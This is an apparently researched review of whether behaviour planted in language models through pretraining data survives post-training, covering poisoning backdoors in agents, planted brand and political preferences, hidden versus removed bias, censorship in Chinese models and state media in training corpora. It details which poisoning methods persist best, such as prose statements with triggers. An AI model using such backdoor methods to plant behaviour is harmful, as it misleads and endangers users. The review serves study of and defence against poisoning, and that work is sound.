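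| Weights | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries | Success per try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

If every try had the same probability p of success, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

For the middle model, with p = 0.109, that gives about 98%, nearly twice the observed figure. Differences between training runs account for part of the gap, since the three runs at that size ranged from 24% to 84%. The rest arises because the backdoor worked much more reliably on some prompts than on others.

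These tests used ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request as the trigger. A second trigger, a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, worked much less often. In the largest model, it succeeded on 10.5% of prompts and 1.8% of tries.

Hu and colleagues used this weaker trigger to test smaller amounts of poison in the largest model. The 1.4% success rate with 2,500 documents comes from one such run and again counts prompts with at least one success; the rate per try was 0.07%. A run with 50,000 documents succeeded on only 0.8% of prompts, so at these levels chance differences between runs probably matter more than the amount of poison. With 250 documents, which was enough to plant Souly and colleagues' gibberish behaviour, the finished agent did not issue the command in any of five runs across all three model sizes.

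### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

The form of the planted text made a large difference. In one version, the documents imitated dialogues in which the trigger appeared and an assistant replied with the command. In the other, they stated the rule as a routine fact in ordinary prose. When post-training was complete, the largest model trained on statements issued the command in 50.9% of tries, compared with 0.1% for the one trained on dialogues.

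Hu and colleagues suggest that dialogues teach a habit of response, which clean conversations overwrite, while statements teach a belief about what a situation requires. Post-training can show an agent how to use its tools without contradicting that belief. This fits *Believe It or Not*, in which models applied implanted beliefs to tasks the training documents had never mentioned.

But behaviour learned by imitation can also last. Zhang and colleagues' planted chats created a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, and it survived SFT and DPO almost perfectly. Gibberish may be easier to preserve because the model only has to stop making sense, whereas Hu and colleagues' agent had to reproduce an exact command in a format it had learned later.

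Even the successful backdoor was a single fixed command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviour that a model can't reduce to a memorised string would be as durable. An allegiance would be this kind of behaviour.

### Why size could help in one case and hurt in another

Other experiments give mixed results on whether larger models retain planted behaviour more strongly. Zhang and colleagues found that prompt leaking increased with model size, but they saw no clear pattern for the other behaviours they tested. The backdoor that Zhan and colleagues studied lasted best in the mid-sized of their three models. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), up to 91% of one backdoor's effect survived later fine-tuning in a model with 0.5 billion weights, compared with 4% in a model with 1.5 billion.

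The most obvious difference between the harmful command and the brand preferences is that the command depends on a trigger. As the persistence view holds, clean examples without the trigger do little to discourage a backdoor. A larger model may also distinguish triggered inputs from ordinary ones more precisely, so training on ordinary inputs would disturb the backdoor less. A general preference lacks this protection. If SFT teaches a larger model to give balanced answers, the model may do so for aircraft manufacturers even if none of the training examples are about them. Better generalisation could therefore preserve a backdoor but remove a general preference.

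Two results count against making this a general rule. The backdoor that faded in the model with 1.5 billion weights had a trigger. The model in *Alignment Pretraining* that was trained on text about well-behaved AI had no trigger and was five times the size of the largest brand model, but it still behaved much better than the ordinary model after SFT and DPO. That paper also cites evidence that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining, especially when they are larger or were pretrained on more data.

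Triggered and general behaviour aren't sharply distinct either. Hu and colleagues' ordinary-text trigger worked just as well on new examples of the same pattern as on those in the planted documents, so the model had learned a category of input. A brand preference also applies only to a category of input, questions about those brands. The amount of clean text in the category may matter more. Boeing and Airbus, for example, appear all over the web in text that doesn't share the planted preference.

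### How closely post-training has to match

Post-training might remove planted behaviour only when the training covers similar situations. This would explain the results for harmful requests, which are common in ordinary safety data. It would also explain the results of *Alignment Pretraining*, whose safety examples had little to do with the planted traits. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI became slightly worse during post-training, which the paper attributes to that mismatch.

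Further training can remove a backdoor without including its exact trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second backdoor into an 8-billion-weight model that already had one from fine-tuning, as a developer might do without knowing the first one's trigger. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two different languages, the original backdoor never survived intact, although its trigger sometimes started producing the second backdoor's behaviour.

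Huang and colleagues then trained the model to behave normally when it encountered the second trigger. After this training, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. This gives some support to Forethought's suggestion that developers implant their own passwords and train the model to ignore them. However, the experiment used only one model, whose internal activity still contained traces of the original trigger.

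Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because planted behaviour sometimes survives closely related training and sometimes disappears after unrelated training. Hu and colleagues' agents kept the harmful command after training on tens of thousands of clean command-line examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026, *Alignment midtraining for animals*) trained an 8-billion-weight model on documents favourable to animal welfare, and it scored 76.8% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals. A version trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40.4%. After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction training, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, too close to distinguish.

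That experiment also supports only limited conclusions about statements and imitation. The documents were much more effective at first, but the model given them was trained on 27 times as many tokens about animals, and the advantage soon disappeared. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained their model on the documents after post-training, which they think may explain why the effect faded while the one in *Alignment Pretraining* lasted.

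The form of the text doesn't easily explain the disagreement about model size either. The brand experiment planted only questions and answers, so its effects might have lasted longer if the researchers had used prose statements. But in Hu and colleagues' experiment, dialogues had very little success and they too worked best in the largest model, so changing the form altered how well the backdoor worked without reversing the trend.

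### What the two tests measured

Some of the disagreement could come from measurement. Hu and colleagues counted their backdoor as working if it succeeded at least once in 32 tries, which makes it look more reliable. That didn't create the upward trend with model size, because the success rate per try rose too. They also had no meaningful baseline for measuring how much of the backdoor post-training removed, because the base models couldn't yet act as agents. The brand experiment has a baseline from before SFT, and the decline in larger models is measured against it.

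The brand test compares the probabilities of two one-sided answers that the researchers supplied, but after SFT a model may be unlikely to generate either. It might instead generate an answer that describes both manufacturers' safety records as good but is mostly about Boeing's, and the test could miss that kind of bias.

The model sizes also barely overlap. The largest brand model had 1.3 billion weights, fewer than the middle model in the command experiment. Untriggered preferences may fade more as models grow to about a billion weights, then fade less as they grow beyond that. Zhang and colleagues tested untriggered comparisons in models of up to 7 billion weights, but they had no figure from before post-training, so they couldn't say what share of the effect had survived.

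The trigger seems the most likely main reason for the opposite trends, with the amount of clean text relevant to each behaviour also playing a part. This is a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could plant a preference for Kestria over the country downstream in four versions of the same corpus. The preference would depend on a trigger in two of the versions. Of the two versions with a trigger and the two without, one each would use prose statements and the other would use dialogues. They would train models of at least four sizes on each version, from a few hundred million weights to 7 billion or more, with the same amounts of clean and planted text every time.

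Each base model would then go through two kinds of post-training, identical except that one would include even-handed answers about disputes between countries. Neither would include the trigger. Before and after every stage, the models would answer the same questions, and the researchers would record how often a single answer favoured Kestria. They would first give base models a few sample questions and answers, so that a lack of practice with the format wouldn't hide the preference. They would also run the probability test on the same models.

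If the trigger is responsible, larger models should retain the triggered preference better than smaller models do, and the untriggered one less well, whether the documents are statements or dialogues. If the form of the text is responsible, the trend with model size should instead depend on which of those forms the documents take. A large difference between the two kinds of post-training would show that coverage matters, and a difference that grew with model size would suggest that larger models apply the even-handed examples more broadly. If written answers and the probability test gave different trends for the same models, the difference in measurement method would explain at least part of the present disagreement.

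This would require 16 poisoned pretraining runs, plus an unpoisoned model at each size. A smaller version could start from Hu and colleagues' training process, whose largest pretraining run took four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. Adding an untriggered preference at the same three model sizes and changing nothing else would test the leading explanation directly.

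## Whether post-training removes political slant or only hides it

A chatbot that gives balanced answers about Kestria may have lost a slant it picked up in pretraining, or it may have learned not to show the slant in conversations like those in its post-training. A hidden slant could return when a user rewords a question or a company fine-tunes the model for a new job.

### How to tell removal from hiding

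Suppose a base model favours Kestria and the assistant built from it seems neutral. Testers can check for a hidden slant by rewording their questions, asking in another language, having the model continue plain text instead of answering as an assistant, or training it a little further. If any of these brings the slant back, post-training only hid it; otherwise, post-training removed it.

The checks can mislead without a comparison. Almost any model will praise the dam when asked to continue a text that opens like a Kestrian government newspaper, so the opening shouldn't suggest a particular source. Testers who switch languages should compare the answers with the base model's answers in the same language. If the further training favours Kestria, it may teach the slant instead of revealing it, so testers should give the same training to a model that never had the slant. Even then, repeated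 clean results can't quite prove that the slant is gone, because one later reappearance would prove that post-training had only hidden it.

Tests for racial bias can mislead if they use only one kind of question. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews research in which models, especially those fine-tuned with human feedback, showed little overt prejudice when a prompt stated someone's race but substantial bias when it signalled race through African American English. Testers who used only the first kind of prompt would have wrongly concluded that the bias was gone.

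### Political text at each stage of training

In 2023 Feng and colleagues traced political bias in language models to their pretraining corpora. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) reports that Feng's team found that a corpus's slant predicted how a model behaved on contested topics.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the slant of the training text itself. They sampled about 1.4 million English documents from the training data of three openly documented models and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

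| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training data had less political content than the pretraining data, but that content was more one-sided. The real imbalance may be larger than measured, because the labelling missed left-leaning news articles more often than right-leaning ones.

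Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, including migration and environmental protection. They scored the text on each issue as

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

which runs from −1 to 1. To score the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice services, putting each one to the model in 72 versions, 30 times per version.

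The Olmo 3 base model's positions on the eight issues correlated at 0.92 with those in its pretraining corpus, where 1 would be a perfect match. After SFT, its positions correlated at 0.96 with those in the SFT data. The base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant, though less consistently.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each rests on eight points, and the pretraining corpora are so similar to one another (0.96 on average) that Olmo 3 would probably match Falcon 2's corpus nearly as well as its own. The correlations therefore can't show which text a model's opinions came from. Olmo 3's post-training data also leaned the same way as its pretraining data, so nothing in post-training countered the slant, and the correlations provide little evidence about whether post-training can remove it.

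### Preferences that date from pretraining

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) used harmless subjects to trace where preferences come from. They asked Olmo 3 7B to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly. They made each request 30 times in the same words, then in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a preference deep if one answer dominated the direct replies and usually appeared in the scenarios too, and shallow if it dominated only the direct replies.

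The base model had a deep preference, meaning one that survives rewording, on 9.8% of the requests, and the fully trained model had one on 12.6%. Shallow preferences rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's deepest preferences matched the base model's favourite answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the shallowest. Deep preferences are therefore more likely than shallow ones to come from pretraining.

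Vo and colleagues also conclude that deep preferences are harder to remove, but that depends on whether the reduction is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of the original rate. Fine-tuning the SFT model on varied answers reduced deep preferences from 10.8% to 6.3% of requests and shallow ones from 25.0% to 14.7%, which is about two-fifths of each. Proportionally, deep preferences were harder to remove only when the researchers changed the model's instructions instead of its weights, which removed 15% of the deep preferences and 23% of the shallow ones.

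*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) also suggests that a model's biases come largely from pretraining. It fine-tuned two base models on each other's instruction data as well as their own, then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently when its survival rate is given instead of its death rate. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. The two base models also differed in size and design, so their pretraining data may not explain the whole difference, and neither this experiment nor the butterfly one involved politics.

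### Slant that post-training creates

The strongest opposing case comes from Bladon and Bent, who compared base and chat versions of seven models from American, French and Chinese developers. They wrote short accounts of disputes between two countries, for example over a downed aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably and which less. They swapped the countries' order and kept the 31 scenarios in which the two questions usually gave consistent results. They measured preference in log-odds,

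log (probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country)

so 0 is neutral and +3 means odds of about 20 to 1 for China.

The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, indistinguishable from neutral, and the chat version scored +2.91. All three Western models moved against China during post-training, and three of the four Chinese models moved in its favour, though only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. With so few developers, a pattern this strong could be due to chance.

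Qwen's preference for China persisted across three other wordings. It also extended to invented countries, among which Qwen rated Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and English-sounding Bretherland lowest. Telling Qwen to be neutral reduced the preference on one question from 3.09 to 1.37. When Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning first, it picked China about as often as the other country, although the underlying probabilities still favoured China slightly.

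The evidence that the base models were neutral is weaker. Bladon and Bent report that six of the seven were close to neutral, but one of the six, Mistral's, gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score means little. They also acknowledge that base models may have biases that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. If so, post-training might have exposed a slant that was already there.

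Other experiments confirm that post-training can create preferences. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) followed a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model through training and found that its preference for harmless options barely changed until DPO, then jumped. A sibling model never acquired this preference, apparently because its DPO data ranked responses by the quality of their reasoning rather than by assistant behaviour. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that SFT usually sets a model's values, and that preference training changes them much only when the preferred and rejected answers express clearly different values.

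Post-training can shift a model's political opinions even if the data doesn't mention politics. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained "teacher" models to favour the typical opinions of one social group or another, such as Democrats or Republicans. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the teachers' answers to ordinary tasks, including mathematics problems. In every combination they tried, the smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers' did. Developers often use one model to write training examples for another, so an assistant could pick up a slant that isn't in its own corpus.

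### One question asked in two ways

An invented example shows why testers need more than one kind of question to find out where a slant came from. They ask a base model and the assistant trained from it whether Kestria was right to build the dam, and each model answers yes or no 100 times. Each model then continues a neutral sentence about the decision 100 times, and raters judge which side each continuation favours. On either test, a model with no slant would favour Kestria about 50 times.

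| What happened | Base, yes or no | Base, continuation | Assistant, yes or no | Assistant, continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training removed a slant | 52 | 70 | 50 | 51 |
| Post-training hid a slant | 52 | 70 | 50 | 68 |
| Post-training created a slant | 52 | 50 | 75 | 72 |
| Post-training exposed a slant | 52 | 70 | 75 | 72 |

Only the continuations distinguish a removed slant from a hidden one, or a created slant from an exposed one, because the yes-or-no results are the same within each pair. Most of Bladon and Bent's results come from forced choices like the yes-or-no question, so Qwen could belong in either of the last two rows. A model that fits the first row would still need to be tested in other languages and after further training before anyone could call its slant removed.

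### Retraining a model to change its politics

Liu and colleagues came closest to running the further-training check on political opinions. They used 200 survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They applied SFT on different mixtures of those answers to make eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then trained each version again on a new mixture.

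A second round of SFT on roughly balanced examples brought every version to an even split. DPO on balanced examples left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to reach an even split.

The researchers then tested how stable the new opinions were by briefly fine-tuning each model on the opposite party's answers. The table shows how many of each model's partisan answers switched sides.

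| Party favoured at first → at the end | Switched, one later training stage | Switched, two later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic → Democratic | 26% | 28% |
| Republican → Democratic | 37% | 83% |
| Republican → Republican | 20% | 25% |
| Democratic → Republican | 35% | 62% |

Further training switched a model's party more easily if the model had already changed sides than if it had favoured one party throughout. By this test, the later training stages had partly hidden the first preference. Prompting did not reveal that preference, as at most 6% of the converted models' answers switched when the researchers told the models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer.

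However, the first preference came from SFT on a narrow set of questions, not from pretraining. The researchers also measured removal on reworded versions of questions covered in the training. The results don't show how post-training would affect a slant that was spread across thousands of varied articles, or whether balanced examples about one dispute would change what a model writes about another.

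### Drift back toward the pretraining corpus

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory of why later training might leave earlier tendencies in place. They treat training as compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. When new training disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier dataset should change in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

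(size of dataset) × (change in the model's fit to it) ≈ the same for every dataset

If the pretraining corpus is a thousand times larger than the post-training data, the model's fit to the post-training data should change a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining corpus, so the effects of post-training would fade first.

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a new one. They saved three versions of each model during supervised fine-tuning and trained each version on text written by another. Across three Llama models and three datasets, training a later version on an earlier version's text always gave a lower loss than the reverse. This fits the prediction, though an earlier version's text might simply be easier to learn.

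The second prediction, rebound, is that heavier post-training wears off faster. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and did the same with safe and unsafe answers. Models with more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower after the negative training. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

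This doesn't establish that a political slant would come back by itself, because the negative examples taught the same behaviour that the researchers then measured, and the researchers never tested political opinions. Later work suggests that the kind of further training matters. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes the drift mainly to examples whose answers differ most from what the post-trained model would have written. Fine-tuning a chatbot on ordinary invoices might therefore cause little drift in its answers about Kestria.

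Even if the theory holds for politics, drift can restore only as much slant as the base model had. A government that dominates the text on a subject would therefore gain more from drift than someone who planted a few hundred articles.

### Facts that remain under censorship

Chinese models are a real example of post-training that suppresses answers to some questions. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, often avoided questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. In early 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained it to answer them. The model card for the retrained version, *R1 1776*, describes a test of more than 1,000 sensitive questions in several languages and reports that the model reasoned as well as the original.

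R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek R1, shows that further training can undo censorship, but it is weak evidence that the model knew the censored facts before the retraining. The retraining used about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. It also supplied factual answers, so the model could have learned the facts from those.

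Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues avoided this problem in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). They asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on censored subjects and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. The models often gave false answers but occasionally true ones. They became more truthful when they continued plain text outside the chat format, and after training that encouraged honesty on unrelated subjects. That training contained none of the censored facts, so the models must already have learned them. No method eliminated the false answers.

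Here post-training clearly hid knowledge without removing it. A slant is different from knowledge, because a model can know every argument for the Kestrian dam and still not favour Kestria. In one successful plain-text test, the prompt also presented the answer as coming from an unbiased AI. Such a prompt works well for bringing out facts, but it is a poor test of which side a model takes when nobody suggests one.

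The source of the censorship is also uncertain. *R1dacted* (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and V3 censored only about 13% of them. Using only prompts that R1 had censored exaggerates the difference between the models, but a gap this wide suggests that much of the censorship came from R1's own later training. Some of it may not be in the weights, because *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers on China-sensitive subjects differed from those of other models, but that the copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service didn't show this difference.

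However, software around the model can't be the whole explanation. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models, even those with downloadable weights, refused requests about political activity in China more often than the same requests about other countries. In Chinese, the models more often changed the subject instead of refusing. A tester who counted only refusals could mistake that for greater openness.

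### What a developer can conclude from neutral answers

No published experiment appears to have given a model a political slant through pretraining, trained it to answer neutrally, and then run all four checks. Until someone does this, neutral answers in chat are poor evidence that post-training has removed a slant. Slanted answers are equally poor evidence of a slanted corpus unless testers have also examined the base model using more than multiple-choice questions.

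These results don't fully support DFRLab's claim that only full retraining can fix propaganda in the weights. Liu and colleagues completely changed a model's partisan answers with ordinary SFT, although the change was easier to reverse than a preference present from the start. A developer who knows about a slant towards Kestria can therefore probably correct what users see, but should test the model again after any further fine-tuning. If the developer doesn't know about the slant, general post-training might counteract it only by chance, and Olmo 3's political post-training data pushed in the same direction as its pretraining corpus.

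## How state-controlled media shapes models through ordinary training data

The volume view holds that a government can tilt models simply by controlling its country's press. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), who argue for this view, published its fullest test in *Nature*. *State media control influences large language models* combines five studies of China with a comparison of 37 other countries.

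### Influence through the supply of text

Waight and colleagues distinguish two kinds of institutional influence on models. A government can regulate a developer, as China regulates DeepSeek. It can also shape the text that developers everywhere collect, even if it has no contact with them and no interest in AI.

Suppose Kestria's government sends every newspaper the same article in praise of the dam, while its censors take down reports about the flooded villages. A crawler will find plenty of praise in Kestrian and hardly any criticism. Even if the government meant only to influence its own citizens, a model trained on those pages learns from the same one-sided coverage. Waight and colleagues describe the mechanism as similar to data poisoning, except that it can happen without anyone intending it.

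They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and that few people speak outside the institution's country. A small side study of vaccine schedules suggested that public health communication can influence models too.

### State text in an open corpus

The first study looked for Chinese state text in CulturaX, a public corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens built from Common Crawl. Its Chinese portion has about 189 million documents. For comparison, the researchers used two sets of articles that they knew the state had written or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both sets state-coordinated media.

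To find copied passages, they counted the five-word sequences in each document and calculated

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a and b are the two documents' lists of counts. The result is 0 if the documents share no sequence and 1 if they have the same sequences in the same proportions. The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

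About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion. Pages about football and the weather matched at around that rate. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most shared passages or official phrases with the state's articles rather than reprinting them in full. A developer who blocked every state outlet would therefore leave most of this text in the corpus.

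Such text is 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia if all documents containing matching text are compared with only the pages on Wikipedia's own site. This comparison leaves out copies of Wikipedia articles elsewhere. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state's, the ratio fell to about 12.

### Phrases that commercial models had memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested their models for traces of state-coordinated media. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases especially characteristic of state-coordinated media and 1,000 characteristic of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked how closely the model's continuation matched the other ten.

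Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. They completed the state phrases at least as often as the other phrases.

Many of the phrases were official slogans that appear all over the Chinese web, so a model could have learned them without training on any scripted article. The researchers therefore repeated the test with randomly chosen short paragraphs from scripted articles, and the models reproduced some of those too. This is good evidence that the articles, or copies of them, were in the training data. It is not evidence about the models' attitudes, because a model can reproduce a slogan without favouring the government that wrote it.

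### An experiment on cause

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers started with the base version of Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles scripted by the state;
- other articles from state-controlled media, similar in subject, date and length;
- general web pages from CulturaX that didn't match the state's text.

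The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and fine-tuned each copy on the same English instructions. GPT-4o then compared the copies' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the fine-tuning.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in Chinese almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on 64,000 general web pages both answered that it is. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

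This is evidence that the extra training text caused the slant, because the models differed only in that text. The comparison with other state-controlled news also shows that the scripted articles had an effect beyond that of Chinese text about the same events. The slant survived fine-tuning too, although the fine-tuning was short, used general instructions in English, and was much milder than a company's post-training.

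The size of the effect is harder to generalize to a commercial model. Llama 2 trained on the scripted articles last, with no other text mixed in, whereas matching text made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. The 6,400 figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many articles a government would need to get into an ordinary corpus. The 80% figure also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. A replication with the newer Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions.

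The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, both of which share some written characters with Chinese. It also appeared in English. From this pattern, Waight and colleagues predicted that if commercial models had learned from state-coordinated media, they would describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in Chinese and English

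To test the prediction, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which language each answer was originally in. The assistants rated the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time on other questions, where the result was about what guessing would produce.

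A larger test used 828 questions about six countries, with a language model as the judge. On China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable this often:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The larger model from each company had the larger gap. Several of the models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but they showed no consistent pattern for Britain or the United States.

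The fifth study found the same gap with questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of Chinese-language users' political requests to ChatGPT, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document. A slant in those answers could reach readers who never used a chatbot.

The models in the paper are now old, so *Model Audit*, a page on its companion website, repeats the tests on newer ones. It reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other commercial models tested all still favour China more in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap, with the Chinese answer more favourable 59% of the time, because its English answers about China were already strongly favourable. Looking only at the gap between languages could make a model that is slanted in both seem neutral, so *Cross-Model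 Audit* compares different models' answers in the same language. V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese.

### Thirty-seven countries compared

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language, so that one government's media policy would affect most of the text in that language. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

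The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its leaders and institutions, compared with their answers in English. For the freest countries, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly more critical in the national language. The pattern held when the researchers compared against Spanish instead of English, and for three of the four models when they compared against Chinese. It didn't appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, so the models aren't simply more polite about every government when they answer in the language of a country with a controlled press.

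*Cross-National Audit* reports the same relationship in newer models. It excludes questions that a model refused to answer, which were 2.5% of the total for GPT-5.5 but 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

This part of the evidence is correlational. Countries with a controlled press differ from those with a free one in many other ways, including wealth and how much attention AI companies pay to their languages. The Llama experiment doesn't have this problem, but it used a small model trained in an artificial way. Waight and colleagues needed the experiment to show that state text can cause a slant, and the audits to show that real products are slanted where their theory predicts. They argue that state media control best explains the results of all six studies together.

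That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the gap state media causes. The direct test would be to pretrain two large models on corpora that differ only in whether they contain state-influenced text. The researchers considered training many models from scratch too expensive. A corpus without such text would also be hard to build, because censorship affects pages that the state never wrote.

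### State media from 136 countries

When *Nature*'s reviewers accepted the paper, no one had yet counted state media across the world's languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, released in October 2026, reports such a count for FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. Li, Haider and colleagues used a list of state media outlets to extract every page from those outlets' sites, which gave them 118 million articles in 114 languages. They also labelled each outlet as editorially independent, like the BBC, or controlled, like Russia's RT.

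In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying the figures gives

controlled: 0.36% × 0.39 ≈ 0.14% in 2013, and 0.19% × 0.93 ≈ 0.18% in 2025

so the controlled outlets' share of all English pages grew only a little. The independent outlets' share fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. The paper attributes the last part of that fall, from 2024 on, to publishers blocking crawlers. The 93% also depends on recent labels, which class broadcasters funded by the US government as controlled. With labels from 2022, the figure for 2025 is 82%.

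State media matter far more in some smaller languages:

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The label "controlled" also covers outlets that belong to foreign governments, such as Radio Free Europe and Radio Free Asia, American broadcasters that publish in several languages. Some of the controlled text in these languages may therefore criticise the local government.

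Li and colleagues' low figure for Chinese is compatible with that of Waight and colleagues, which is eight times as high. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, whereas most of the text that Waight and colleagues matched had spread to other sites. The figures in the table could therefore greatly understate state influence, at least in countries that script the news as China does.

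Li and colleagues let four models retrieve these articles while answering questions about disputed territories, and the answers moved towards the claims of whichever country's media the models retrieved. They didn't train any models on the articles.

### Other explanations for the gap

Post-training could make a model's answers differ between languages even if the corpus were balanced. Bladon and Bent found that Qwen's preference for China appeared only after post-training, and *We're Cooked!* (2026), summarising their work, adds that the language of the prompt amplifies such biases. American companies probably don't train their models to praise Beijing in Chinese, but they may do most of their political post-training in English. That would make English answers more balanced or more critical and leave answers in other languages closer to the corpus. Post-training would then explain why the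 languages differ, but the slant in the Chinese answers would still come from the training text.

The comparison with Spanish counts against the idea that something specific to English causes the whole pattern. A better test would compare base models with the assistants made from them, in several languages. That is difficult because base models' survey answers can vary too much with the wording to reveal a bias, according to research cited in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026).

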